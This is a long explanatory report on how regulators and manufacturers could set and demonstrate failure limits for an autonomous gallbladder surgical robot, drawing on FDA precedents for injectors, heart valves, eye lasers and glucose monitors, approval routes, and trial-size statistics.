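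Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. The exam therefore concentrates on known weaknesses, and these percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use. It is also too small to show a low failure rate. A model that consistently answered all 136 families correctly could still fail on up to 2.2% of similar families, even if the families were a random sample.

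A consistency test could still help with the gallbladder robot, partly because it needs no reference answers from surgeons. Testers could show the duct-finding network the same recorded moment many times, with small changes in brightness, camera angle or smoke. If it chose the left tube in some versions and the right tube in others, at least one choice would be wrong. The robot could run the same check during an operation and stop if the answers differed. The check would not detect a network that chose the wrong tube every time.

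### Forecasting rare behaviour

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to predict harmful answers too rare to appear in an ordinary test. For each prompt in a set, they estimated the probability that the model would give a particular kind of harmful answer. They then looked at how the highest probabilities grew with the number of prompts and extended the trend to larger sets. They reported useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

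This forecasting method is similar to extrapolating from the smallest distances between blade and duct, and it has the same weakness. It covers prompts like those in the test, but can miss a new kind of prompt that leads to different behavior. It also relies on estimating small probabilities for individual prompts, which is practical for software that can answer the same prompt thousands of times. Testers could make these estimates for the robot's planning software using recorded images, but not for real cuts.

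### What formal proofs can cover

A formal proof can show that a program obeys a rule for every input in a stated range, which leaves no statistical uncertainty about those inputs. Verification programs can check some rules for small neural networks, such as those in the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Each of these networks has only five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. Engineers can write a rule such as "if the other aircraft is far away and slow, do not advise a sharp turn" as limits on these numbers.

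For some neural networks that analyze images, engineers can prove that changing every pixel by a tiny amount will not change the output. Such a proof could rule out some errors caused by noise in a surgical camera, but it doesn't cover inflamed tissue, which changes the image in ways that no simple limit on pixel values describes.

Proofs are more useful for the ordinary software around the network. Engineers could prove that the robot never sends a cutting command before the surgeon has approved it, that a stop command always takes priority, or that the commanded speed never exceeds a limit. These proofs would still depend on assumptions about the hardware and sensors, and they wouldn't show that the surgeon had approved cutting the right tube.

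Proofs may also become easier to produce. Kelly and colleagues note that AI systems have contributed to machine-checked proofs in advanced mathematics. But engineers first have to state exactly what they want to prove. This is fairly easy for speed and force, but for misidentification they would need a mathematical description of every image in which a particular tube is the cystic duct, and nobody has one.

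## Medical devices that already carry numerical failure limits

The FDA has published numerical failure limits for several kinds of medical device, unlike the gallbladder robot's limit of 1 in 1,000, which is invented. The strictest described here applies to emergency injectors, which may fail no more than once in 100,000 uses. Manufacturers can support that figure without running 300,000 tests because they can measure how close each injector comes to failing. Makers of heart valves, eye lasers and glucose monitors have to study patients, and the failure rates they can demonstrate are much higher.

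### One chance to inject

An emergency injector delivers a drug to someone with a life-threatening condition, such as a severe allergic reaction or an opioid overdose. It works only once, so nobody can test it before use, and the patient or a bystander may have only one chance to use it. For these reasons, the FDA's draft guidance *Technical Considerations for Demonstrating Reliability of Emergency-Use Injectors* (2020) recommends that manufacturers show a success rate of 99.999% with 95% confidence.

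To set its limit for injectors, the FDA referred to ISO 14971, a medical device risk management standard that gives example labels for different failure rates. Failures at around 1 in 10,000 count as "probable". In the FDA's experience, injectors that fail this often are likely to harm an unacceptable number of patients and may have to be recalled. Failures below 1 in 1,000,000 count as "improbable". The FDA would have preferred a rate that low, but thought that requiring it with current technology could delay new products or cause drug shortages. It settled on 1 in 100,000, which recent applications had shown to be achievable.

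If people used these injectors in a million emergencies a year, the three rates would result in 100, 10 and 1 failures. The FDA did not estimate how many people a shortage would harm, so it relied on judgement when it chose to accept 10 failures rather than 1.

The limit covers only failures of the device itself. The FDA addresses users' mistakes in separate guidance, so an injector could meet the limit even if 1 user in 100 held it the wrong way round. The gallbladder robot's limit is broader because it includes injuries that the supervising surgeon fails to prevent.

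The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can propose a different figure, for example for a drug that meets an urgent unmet need. The FDA asked for comments by June 2020, but in March 2026 its website still marked the document as a draft that was not for implementation. Manufacturers still take the number seriously. Kindeva's *Industry Perspective* (2025), a July 2025 presentation by a company that makes injectors, gave 99.999% as the FDA's recommendation.

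### Measuring margins instead of counting failures

To demonstrate the limit directly, a manufacturer would have to fire 299,572 injectors without a failure, and none could be used afterward. The FDA also wants enough data from each test group, so testing new and aged injectors separately would double that number.

The FDA describes an approach based on a fault tree with failure to inject at the top. The manufacturer supplies evidence for the probability of each basic cause and checks whether the causes are independent. Many of the causes depend on something measurable, such as the force needed to start the injection or the length of exposed needle. The manufacturer can use a sample of measurements to calculate a statistical tolerance interval, a range that contains at least a stated share of all units, at a stated confidence level.

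If the measurements follow a normal distribution, the upper end of the interval is the sample's average plus *k* times its standard deviation. The factor *k* depends on the share, the confidence level and the sample size. The FDA gives no worked example, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose an injector counts as a failure if it takes more than 25 newtons to activate. The manufacturer tests 60 injectors and finds an average of 15 newtons and a standard deviation of 1.8. For 99.999% of units at 95% confidence, *k* is about 5.07, so the upper limit is 15 + 5.07 × 1.8 = 24.1 newtons. This is below 25, so the design passes for this cause of failure. If the manufacturer had only counted successes, 60 out of 60 would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 5%.

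A slightly more variable product needs a larger sample. The table shows the result if the standard deviation is 2.0 newtons.

| Injectors measured | *k* | Upper limit | Within 25 newtons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.51 | 26.0 newtons | No |
| 60 | 5.07 | 25.1 newtons | No |
| 100 | 4.86 | 24.7 newtons | Yes |
| 300 | 4.59 | 24.2 newtons | Yes |

Stricter limits are also much easier to meet this way than by counting failures. The limit of 1 in 100,000 has to cover every cause in the fault tree, so a single cause might be allowed only 1 in 1,000,000. Counting failures would then take ten times as many tests. With 60 measurements, *k* rises only from 5.07 to 5.64, and the manufacturer could pass by reducing the standard deviation from 1.8 to 1.7 newtons.

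As with extrapolating from the distance between blade and duct, the weakness is that the result depends on a part of the curve that nobody has observed. The sample can also miss a separate kind of fault. If 1 injector in 1,000 left the factory without a spring, a sample of 60 would have a 94% chance of including none of them, even though the failure rate would be 100 times the limit. Factory controls have to catch such faults. The FDA's example of an acceptable plan includes checks on incoming parts, tests on each batch before release, and a set level of rejected parts that triggers an investigation.

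Manufacturers also have to test injectors in the state in which patients will use them. Before taking measurements, they precondition finished injectors by exposing them to conditions such as shipping, vibration, drops, extreme temperatures, low air pressure and dust. The injectors also have to work until their expiry date, so manufacturers may age them artificially, but they need evidence that this matches real ageing. If an injector fails, they trace the cause, add it to the fault tree if it is new, and may have to repeat the test. If they change the design or manufacturing, they must check which branches of the tree the change affects.

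### Comparing new heart valves with old ones

A replacement heart valve can stay in the body for decades and can cause clots, bleeding, leaks or infection. *The Story of OPC* (Grunkemeier, 2023) recounts how the limits for new valves came from the record of earlier ones. The surgeon Albert Starr, who implanted the first successful valve in 1960, arranged to follow his patients for life. By 1992, a review could draw on 81 publications covering about 224,000 valve-years (one valve-year is one valve in use for one year). At a workshop in 1993, the FDA proposed randomised trials of new valves, while the manufacturers' association proposed comparing them with published complication rates. The FDA adopted the manufacturers' proposal in its 1994 guidance.

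The average complication rates for accepted heart valves are called objective performance criteria. A new valve had to be shown, with 95% confidence, to have less than twice the average rate of each complication. The researchers who first suggested the factor of two described their criteria as "arbitrary". The usual sample of 800 valve-years is based on a complication with an average rate of 1.2% a year. In 800 valve-years, an average valve would have about 10 such complications and a valve at the limit about 19. That difference is large enough for an average valve to pass 80% of the time.

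The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2017) for the Avalus valve, for example, describes a study of 864 patients at up to 36 hospitals, with 834 patient-years of data from the 31st day after surgery onwards. The plan was to examine patients every year for five years, but the FDA approved the valve when only 100 had reached the two-year visit. A laboratory test that opened and closed valves 200 million times, equivalent to five years of use, provided evidence about longer-term wear.

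| Complication | Rate per year | Upper 95% bound | Limit (twice the average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clots that travel through the blood | 1.7% | 2.55% | 5.0% |
| Clots on the valve | 0% | 0.00% | 0.4% |
| Infection | 1.3% | 2.11% | 2.4% |
| Major bleeding | 2.5% | 3.55% | 1.8% |

The bound of 0.00% for clots on the valve can't be right. With no clots in 834 patient-years, an exact calculation gives an upper bound of 0.36% a year, which is only just within the limit. A single clot would have raised the bound to 0.57%, above the limit. A valve with the average clotting rate would have only about a 1 in 5 chance of going 834 patient-years without a clot, so 800 valve-years is too few for the rarest complication. An earlier analysis, in *Safety, effectiveness and haemodynamic performance of a new stented aortic valve bioprosthesis*, required only 400 valve-years, which is too few to show that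 a valve meets the limit even if no clots occur.

Avalus also exceeded its limits for bleeding. The FDA approved it anyway because all the bleeding was related to blood-thinning drugs and did not point to a fault in the valve. That may be a good reason, but anyone setting a failure limit should agree before the study on which explanations would excuse exceeding it.

According to Grunkemeier, a later revision of the international standard lowered the average rates and dropped two of the seven complications. It also stopped requiring statistical significance, so a new valve's measured rate only has to be below twice the average. A valve whose true rate is exactly twice the average would pass about half the time, compared with 5% under the old rule.

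Grunkemeier reports that only one approved valve has left the market because of complications after surgery. It had been approved without the comparison, as a change to an existing valve, and a later analysis showed that it would have failed the comparison. This is encouraging, but one withdrawal is weak evidence about whether approved valves differ in safety. The method also depends on having a record of similar devices. *Considerations and recommendations for the introduction of objective performance criteria* (Head, Mylotte and colleagues, 2016) notes that the FDA has traditionally had stricter requirements for valves inserted through a blood vessel, a newer technique, than for surgical ones.

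### Limits on lost vision

Laser eye surgery is the closest precedent for the gallbladder robot, because a computer directs a laser that permanently removes tissue from the cornea. The FDA's *Checklist of Information Usually Submitted in an Investigational Device Exemptions (IDE) Application* (1996) sets targets for studies of these lasers. Fewer than 5% of patients should lose more than two lines on an eye chart, measured with their best glasses. Fewer than 1% should end up with corrected vision worse than 20/40, the level at which a person has to stand 20 feet away to read what someone with normal vision can read at 40. Adverse events, such as a detached retina, should also affect fewer than 1%.

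The FDA says 300 to 400 patients are usually enough for each type of treatment. It recommends following them for six months after LASIK, in which the surgeon first cuts a flap in the cornea, and for a year after PRK, which has no flap. No more than 10% of patients should drop out within a year, because those who do may differ from those who stay.

A study of 300 patients can establish little about rare harm, as the FDA's table of confidence limits shows. If no patients are harmed, the one-sided upper bound is 0.99%, just inside the 1% target. If three are harmed, it is 2.56%. The FDA does not ask for the bound to be within the target, so a laser that harmed 2 of 300 patients would meet the target even though the true rate could be about 2%.

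Studies have not grown much since then. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) for a new use of Alcon's WaveLight EX500 laser describes a study of 168 people who had both eyes treated and were followed for 12 months. If none of the 336 eyes had a given complication, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.9% counting eyes and 1.8% counting people. The 1.8% bound is safer if a patient's healing or anatomy affects both eyes. One of the 1% targets covers serious adverse events unrelated to the flap, so it excludes some of the harm the whole operation can cause.

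Engineers can test the laser far more precisely than they can predict how an eye will heal. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2024) describes tests of Zeiss's MEL90 in which they fired the laser at plastic plates and compared the depth of the cuts with upper and lower limits. They moved some plates unpredictably to check that the laser could follow a moving eye. Staff test the laser's energy before every treatment, and the machine blocks treatments outside its permitted range.

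### Accuracy limits for glucose monitors

A continuous glucose monitor is a sensor worn on the skin that estimates blood sugar every few minutes. Some monitors control insulin pumps, so a wrong reading can lead to a dose that nobody can take back. US law sets accuracy limits for monitors designed to work with such devices. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) states these limits as lower confidence bounds on the share of readings that are close to a laboratory measurement. A lower bound of 99% on accurate readings is the same as an upper bound of 1% on inaccurate ones.

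The table compares the limits for adults with results for the Dexcom G7 15 Day monitor, from the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. Glucose is in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

| Monitor's reading | Required accuracy | Lower 95% bound must exceed | G7 15 Day result | G7 15 Day lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | Within 15 mg/dL | 85% | 93.2% | 89.3% |
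| Below 70 | Within 40 mg/dL | 98% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| 70–180 | Within 15% | 70% | 85.4% | 83.0% |
| 70–180 | Within 40% | 99% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Above 180 | Within 15% | 80% | 88.9% | 85.4% |
| Above 180 | Within 40% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| All readings | Within 20% | 87% | 93.7% | 92.0% |

The study compared 20,255 pairs of readings from 130 people over the sensor's life of about 15 days. The bounds appear to account for correlated errors in readings from the same person. If the 2,192 pairs below 70 mg/dL had been independent, their lower bound would have been about 92.3% instead of 89.3%. A rough calculation suggests that these pairs carried only as much information as about a hundred independent readings. Robotics researchers who count many readings from a few animals should make the same correction.

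The FDA also bans the most dangerous errors altogether. The monitor must never show more than 180 when the true value is below 70, because a pump might then give insulin to someone who urgently needs sugar. It must also never show less than 70 when the true value is above 180. The G7 study found neither error, but that doesn't prove they never happen. Even if all 7,575 readings above 180 were independent, the true rate of the first error could be as high as 1 in 2,500. Counted by person instead, up to 1 in 44 people could have such an error during a sensor's life.

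A monitor with accurate readings can still have unreliable alarms. The FDA requires manufacturers to report how often alarms are false or missed but sets no numerical limit on either. With its alarm set at 55 mg/dL, the G7 missed 17.4% of episodes below that level, and 53% of its alarms were false. The sensors can also shut themselves off when they detect a fault, and 25 of 131 did so before their 15 days were up. A sensor that has shut off gives no wrong readings but leaves the patient unmonitored, so here too testers have to count shutdowns separately from errors.

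### What carries over to a surgical robot

Only the injectors have a limit stricter than the gallbladder robot's. The last column gives the lowest failure rate that each sample could demonstrate at 95% confidence if it had no failures.

| Device | Example of a limit | Sample | Follow-up | Lowest demonstrable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency injector | 1 failed injection in 100,000 | Invented example: 60 measured units | To the expiry date | 1 in 100,000 for one cause, if the assumed curve is right |
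| Heart valve | Infection in 2.4% of patients a year | 800 valve-years | Five years planned for Avalus | 1 in 270 a year |
| Eye laser | Corrected vision worse than 20/40 in 1% of patients | 300–400 people | 6–12 months | 1 in 100 to 1 in 130 |
| Glucose monitor | 1% of readings above 180 wrong by more than 40% | 130 people for the G7 | About 15 days | 1 in 44 people |

None of the clinical studies was large enough to demonstrate a rate as low as 1 in 1,000. The injector figure is so much lower because injectors are nearly identical and their important differences can be measured. Those differences come mostly from how factories make and store the injectors, so a sample from the production line reflects them.

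A learned policy is different because the variation that matters is between patients. A manufacturer could measure 60 gallbladder robots and show that every motor, camera and blade was within tolerance, and all 60 could still cut the wrong duct in the same patient. The network's confidence score is measurable, but it has no equivalent of the 25-newton boundary, since the score can be high even when the network has identified the wrong duct. Engineers also can't list the basic causes of misidentification as they can list the ways a needle might bend.

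Tolerance intervals are therefore suitable for the robot's mechanical parts. Testers could measure how hard the clips close, or how far the instrument ends up from the position the software commanded. They could first put the instruments through repeated sterilisation and wear, and could include tests with a dirty or badly mounted camera. Hospitals could also copy the laser's safeguards by checking the robot on a test object before each operation and locking it so that it cannot operate on patients outside its approved range.

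The glucose limits are a better model for misidentification. A regulator could set a separate limit for each kind of anatomy and calculate the bounds per patient instead of per video frame.

The heart valve method offers a way to set the limit itself, using surgeons' injury rate as the criterion. The valve criteria cover only complications after the first 30 days, but a robot would cause its injuries during the operation, so the count would have to start with the first clip. If surgeons seriously injure 1 patient in 1,000, a robot would have to show a rate below 2 in 1,000. A robot as safe as the surgeons would need about 9,600 operations to have an 80% chance of passing, the same chance as an average valve. The factor of two would also be hard to defend for an injury this serious, because across 700,000 operations a year it could allow up to 700 more injuries than surgeons cause now.

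## How AI and robotic devices for procedures are approved

The FDA has no general limit on how often a surgical robot may injure patients. Its reviewers judge each robot on the evidence required for its risk class. The FDA allowed most robots now on the American market because they resembled earlier ones, but a robot that clips and cuts by itself has no close predecessor.

### Three routes to the American market

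The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I is for low-risk items such as bandages, class II for moderate risk, and class III for high risk, including heart valves and eye lasers. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) traces the treatment of surgical robots back to AESOP, a 1993 system for positioning the surgeon's camera. The FDA put AESOP in class II and then did the same with later surgical robots.

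Most class II devices in the US use a route called 510(k). The manufacturer names a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale, and shows that the new device has the same use and is as safe and effective. Any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety. Because the test is relative, the manufacturer may never have to measure how often the new device injures patients if nobody measured this for the predicate.

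De Novo classification is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. The FDA writes special controls, which are conditions that later devices of the same type must also meet. Innolitics' *DEN230025* (2024), a copy of the FDA record, lists the special controls for MIRA, a miniature robot for bowel surgery. They include clinical data from before sale and surveillance afterwards. The FDA can waive the surveillance if the earlier evidence is strong enough. The surveillance control does not include a failure rate.

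Class III devices need premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route. The manufacturer has to provide scientific evidence, usually from a clinical study, that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective.

| Route | Comparison | Usual evidence about failures |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A device already on sale | Bench tests, sometimes a clinical study |
| De Novo | None, but special controls apply | Bench tests and often a clinical study |
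| PMA | None | A clinical study, often of a few hundred patients |

A device authorised through De Novo can become the predicate for a later one. The FDA cleared CMR Surgical's Versius Plus for gallbladder removal 14 months after granting De Novo classification to the original Versius (Law, 2025, *FDA clears CMR Surgical's Versius Plus robot*). Dexter received De Novo authorisation for hernia repair in 2024 and 510(k) clearance for gallbladder removal in May 2025, according to BioWorld. Johnson & Johnson's Ottava received De Novo authorisation in July 2026 for operations including gallbladder removal (Iversen, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson gets FDA nod for OTTAVA robotic surgical system*). Surgeons control the instruments of all these robots.

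Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which a series of modest changes leads to a device very unlike the one the FDA first examined. If each of ten successive robots injured 10% more patients than its predicate, the last would injure 2.6 times as many as the original. No ordinary trial could detect any single increase. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (Granados et al., 2026) cites a study of recalled AI devices. Most were recent products with poor clinical validation, often from large companies that had used 510(k). Most AI devices use that route, so the study doesn't prove that it caused the recalls.

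### Risk limits under ISO 14971

Manufacturers normally follow the risk management standard ISO 14971, whichever approval route they take. They list the hazards, estimate the severity and probability of each harm, reduce the risks that are too high, and decide whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. They keep updating the analysis with information from production and use.

As in the fault tree, manufacturers often split the probability of harm into the probability of a hazardous situation, such as a misidentified duct, and the probability that the situation leads to injury. Multiplying these probabilities is misleading if the supervisor fails on the same patients as the robot.

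The standard does not specify an acceptable rate. The manufacturer's managers write a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, taking account of regulations and the state of the art. One company could allow 1 serious duct injury per 1,000 operations and another 1 per 200, and both could follow the standard. The FDA could still reject the second company's robot, but its reviewers would be responding to a limit the company had chosen.

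ISO 14971 also covers harms whose probability can't be estimated, which is common with software. The manufacturer lists the possible consequences and bases its precautions on their severity. For an irreversible cut, this is safer than inventing a low probability. This approach favours design changes, such as a mechanical limit on the blade's movement, over warnings in the manual. But it doesn't produce an injury rate that a certifier could compare with the rate for surgeons.

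According to Granados and colleagues, regulators mostly treat soft-tissue robots as electrical medical equipment because surgeons control them directly. A newer standard, IEC 80601-2-77, is specifically for surgical robots, but Granados and colleagues think it will need further work as robots become more autonomous.

### Autonomous functions already on the market

Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 FDA records and found 49 surgical robots that the agency cleared between 2015 and 2023, including new versions of older machines. They rated the robots' autonomy on a scale that starts at level 1, which covers robots under the surgeon's continuous control, such as the da Vinci. Other researchers call this level 0. Of the 49 robots, 42 were at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3.

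| Robot | Level | Automatic function | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senhance | 2 | Moves the camera and identifies anatomy | 510(k) |
| CorPath GRX | 2 | Makes set movements that help steer instruments through blood vessels | 510(k) |
| AquaBeam | 2 | Removes prostate tissue with a water jet | De Novo |
| TMINI | 2 | Corrects for the surgeon's hand movements in knee surgery | 510(k) |
| Mona Lisa | 3 | Proposes a prostate biopsy plan and positions the needle guide | 510(k) |
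| TSolution One | 3 | Plans and mills bone | 510(k) |
| ARTAS iX | 3 | Selects and harvests hair follicles | 510(k) |

AquaBeam, TSolution One and ARTAS iX already remove tissue from patients automatically, which is an irreversible step. AquaBeam is the most similar to the gallbladder robot because it works on soft tissue, but a doctor maps the area with ultrasound before the jet starts, whereas the gallbladder robot has to identify two tubes that move when it touches them.

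Companies submitted clinical data for 19 of the 49 robots, including six of these seven. Lee and colleagues did not record how many patients the studies included, so readers can't tell from their count which injury rates the studies could rule out. Companies reported machine-learning features to the FDA for only two of the 49 robots, which used them for tasks such as moving the camera and taking measurements. Companies advertised machine learning in three more, but it did not appear in the FDA's summaries of those robots.

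The review did not search PMA records, so it leaves out eye lasers. Assigning levels of autonomy is also a matter of judgement. *Surgery 4.0* (2026) puts bone-milling robots and eye lasers at level 4, because the machine cuts while the surgeon supervises. At a workshop in December 2026, the FDA said it had authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. *The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, still relied on Lee and colleagues' count for levels of autonomy.

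### FDA guidance in late 2026

The FDA published draft guidance on surgical robots in September 2026. The 50-page document covers delays in the controls, instrument movement, software, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). It excludes autonomous robots, although the FDA thinks some of its recommendations may be relevant to them, according to the insurer Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). Manufacturers of autonomous robots therefore have no FDA guidance written for them.

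The workshop in December was partly meant to fill this gap. The agency's announcement, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026), describes it as a forum for manufacturers, clinicians and patients to discuss how to evaluate benefits and risks. The agenda still included basic terminology. The FDA does have experience with autonomy outside surgery. Slides from its device centre list insulin pumps that adjust their own doses and implants that correct abnormal heart rhythms as examples.

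The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices has been a draft since January 2025. It explains what to submit for review and how to manage a device throughout its life. In October 2026 the agency made finalising the guidance a top priority for the next 12 months, according to MedTech Dive's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). A year earlier, the agency had listed it among documents to finish if resources allowed.

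An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 covers devices that use generative AI, which could include a robot whose planning network writes instructions in words. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes a proposal to test such devices on benchmarks before confirming the results in clinical use. The law firm Katten notes that the paper is a basis for discussion, not a policy. Searches for these documents may also need the term "super intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order has federal agencies using instead of "artificial intelligence".

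### Approving updates in advance

Most AI devices on the market have locked models, and a manufacturer that changes one may need a new review. If the FDA reviews a predetermined change control plan along with the original device, the manufacturer can then make the changes specified in the plan without another submission. Guzman and colleagues list the plan's three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

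For the gallbladder robot, the plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the duct-finding network on more recordings of the same kinds of patients. Extending the robot to emergency operations, or letting it do the dissection, would be a new use and need a new review. The fault tree allows 7 misidentifications per 1,000 operations, so the protocol might require 427 new recorded operations without a misidentification. But if surgeons had marked the wrong duct in 5 recordings per 1,000, even a perfect network would have an 88% chance of appearing to fail. The protocol would need to specify how to settle disagreements before anyone sees the results.

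The plan should also cap the number of attempts. A version exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, so if a manufacturer tested 14 such versions, each on new recordings, there would be about an even chance that at least one would pass. The FDA could require a record of every version tested, including those that failed.

Updates are harder to control if the robot relies on another company's general-purpose model, because that company may change the model. The FDA has asked for comments on a system in which model developers could give the agency confidential information for reviewers to consult. The device manufacturer would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). A surgical robot could avoid unplanned changes by using a fixed copy of the model.

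### Evidence from simulators

FDA guidance from 2023 explains how to assess the credibility of computer models in device submissions. The manufacturer states the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role. The evidence required depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could cause. Manufacturers check that the software solves its equations correctly, compare the model's predictions with real measurements and estimate the remaining uncertainty.

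A simulator would need relatively little evidence if it helped choose where to place a camera, but a great deal if it replaced 2,000 operations in a test for duct injuries, because the decision would then depend heavily on it and the harm is permanent. The guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, not standalone machine-learning models, so it would not directly apply to simulators that learn to generate surgical video. The guidance is most useful for the robot's mechanical errors.

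### Europe and the United Kingdom

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, private organisations called notified bodies review most devices above the lowest risk class. A robot that uses its own camera images to decide where to cut could fall into the highest class, which includes devices whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines the treatment. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The regulation sets no general limit on failure rates, but manufacturers can't stop reducing risks just because they have met a limit they set themselves.

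The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need a notified body's review. Manufacturers must manage risks, keep logs, state the system's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. Changes they planned at the first assessment don't require another assessment, much as in the United States. Under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, these duties start no later than August 2028, instead of August 2027. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would revise the Medical Device Regulation and stop the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. The Commission could then introduce AI requirements through the device rules.

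Great Britain still regulates medical devices under rules from 2002 and accepts many that have passed European review. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Granados and colleagues also describe the agency's work with the American and Canadian regulators on common principles for AI devices. Common principles might let a manufacturer use the same evidence in several countries, but its trials would still need to reflect each country's patients and surgeons.

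### Filing for the gallbladder robot

The manufacturer would need permission for a human trial before it could apply to sell the robot. *FDA warns over use of robotically assisted surgical devices*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, notes that American studies that pose a significant risk require FDA oversight. It concerns surgeons who allegedly ran studies of robotic mastectomy without that oversight. The trial application would include results from bench tests, pig organs and live animals.

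The 510(k) route probably wouldn't work for a robot that chooses where to cut. The FDA's entry for one type of surgical robot describes arms that are "controlled by a qualified surgeon", and such a predicate doesn't raise the question of how often the robot itself will choose the wrong tube. The manufacturer could apply for De Novo classification if the FDA thought special controls would manage the risk, and would otherwise need PMA. Lee and colleagues mention speculation that robots at levels 4 and 5 will need PMA.

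The robot's design could affect its approval route. If the robot makes its own decisions while the surgeon watches, it is close to level 4. If it proposes each cut and waits for the surgeon's approval, it is closer to level 3, where existing robots have used 510(k). But surgeons who approve 400 cuts a year may start approving them out of habit, so requiring approval could lower the robot's level by more than it lowers the risk.

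*The robotic PIANO* recommends that each automated function come with a statement that describes its operating conditions, uncertainty, possible failures and handover plan, and identifies who can override it and who is accountable. For this robot, the statement would list the kinds of anatomy it had been tested on and require a surgeon to expose both tubes. The manufacturer would also file its ISO 14971 analysis, the fault tree, the change control plan and the results of the human trial.

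The table shows what trials of different sizes could establish if no patient had a serious duct injury. It assumes five hospitals that each do 200 operations a year and enrol every patient. Doctors would then have to follow each patient for another year.

| Patients | Time to operate on them | Upper 95% bound on the injury rate | Chance that a robot at five times the limit injures nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
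| 30 | 11 days | 9.5% | 86% |
| 300 | 4 months | 1.0% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 2,995 | 3 years | 0.1% | Almost none |

A trial of 300 to 1,000 patients seems feasible and would probably expose a very dangerous robot, but it would not show that a robot met its 0.1% limit. With conservative Bayesian inference, 1,000 injury-free operations could be enough to show this, but only with a strong prior, and no manufacturer has the record to support one.

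Guzman and colleagues, writing for a society of American surgeons, want randomised trials for any technology that can begin an irreversible action by itself. Randomisation would make the comparison with surgeons fairer, but it needs even more patients. If the robot and the surgeons both injured 1 patient in 1,000, a trial would need roughly 25,000 patients to have an 80% chance of showing that the robot's rate was less than 0.1 percentage points higher than the surgeons'. Thirty hospitals would take about four years to treat that many. In a trial of 400 patients, there would be a 67% chance that neither group had a serious duct injury. A trial of that size could still compare more common outcomes, such as bile leaks, operating time and how often surgeons had to take over.

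### Who should govern surgical AI

Many surgeons and researchers think the present rules are too weak for autonomous robots. Guzman and colleagues argue that AI that guides an operation needs stricter rules than AI that helps with diagnosis, because there may be no time to correct its mistakes. They would put autonomous robots in the highest of three risk tiers. However, their examples for that tier include MIRA and Versius, whose instruments the surgeon controls, so it is not entirely clear which devices belong in it.

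Granados and colleagues want regulators to reconsider device classes and make spot checks on systems that keep learning after approval. In King's College London's *AI-powered surgical robots could transform surgery if regulatory gaps are closed* (2026), their co-author Prokar Dasgupta says surgeons must remain the chief decision-makers. A commentary in *JAMA Surgery* argues that surgeons should also lead the governance of surgical AI. It criticizes regulators for not defining human oversight for an operating room, where people have only seconds to decide.

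Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied to that commentary in *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?* (2026). He agrees that responsibility is unclear but opposes giving either the FDA or surgeons the power to keep products off the market. He thinks both tend to protect established interests and slow innovation. He would make manufacturers liable for defects and clinicians liable for the decisions they control, require companies to disclose failures, and let patients choose. Independent organisations could evaluate devices but not block them.

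Liability would give a manufacturer a reason to keep improving its robot after approval. If each serious duct injury cost the manufacturer $500,000, a robot at the maximum allowed injury rate would cost it an average of $500 per operation, and halving that rate would save $250. But a faulty update that injured 270 people would cost $135 million, which could bankrupt a small company before it had compensated everyone. It may also be hard to tell who controlled the decision. If the surgeon exposed the main duct by mistake and the robot then failed to recognise it, both contributed to the injury.

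Disclosure has the same statistical problem as premarket review. After 300 operations without an injury, an honest manufacturer could tell patients only that the risk was probably below 1 in 100. Patients could decide whether to accept that uncertainty, but they couldn't compare two robots whose true injury rates were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500. Somebody would still have to collect outcomes from many hospitals to tell the two apart.

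Manufacturers mostly want regulation changed rather than removed. In November 2026, AdvaMed, their American trade association, asked the FDA to make its draft guidance on surgical robots more risk-based and less prescriptive, according to Targeted News Service. Lee and colleagues, who favour stronger evidence, acknowledge that PMA takes more time and money and could keep smaller companies out of the market. Specialties with few patients might then get no autonomous robots.

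The argument for early access with close follow-up is strongest where patients would otherwise go untreated. ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research, is supporting autonomous robots that treat strokes from inside the blood vessels, as part of a programme worth up to $175.3 million. A stroke patient far from a specialist can lose brain tissue while waiting, so a robot that fails seriously in several per cent of cases might still be much better than no treatment.

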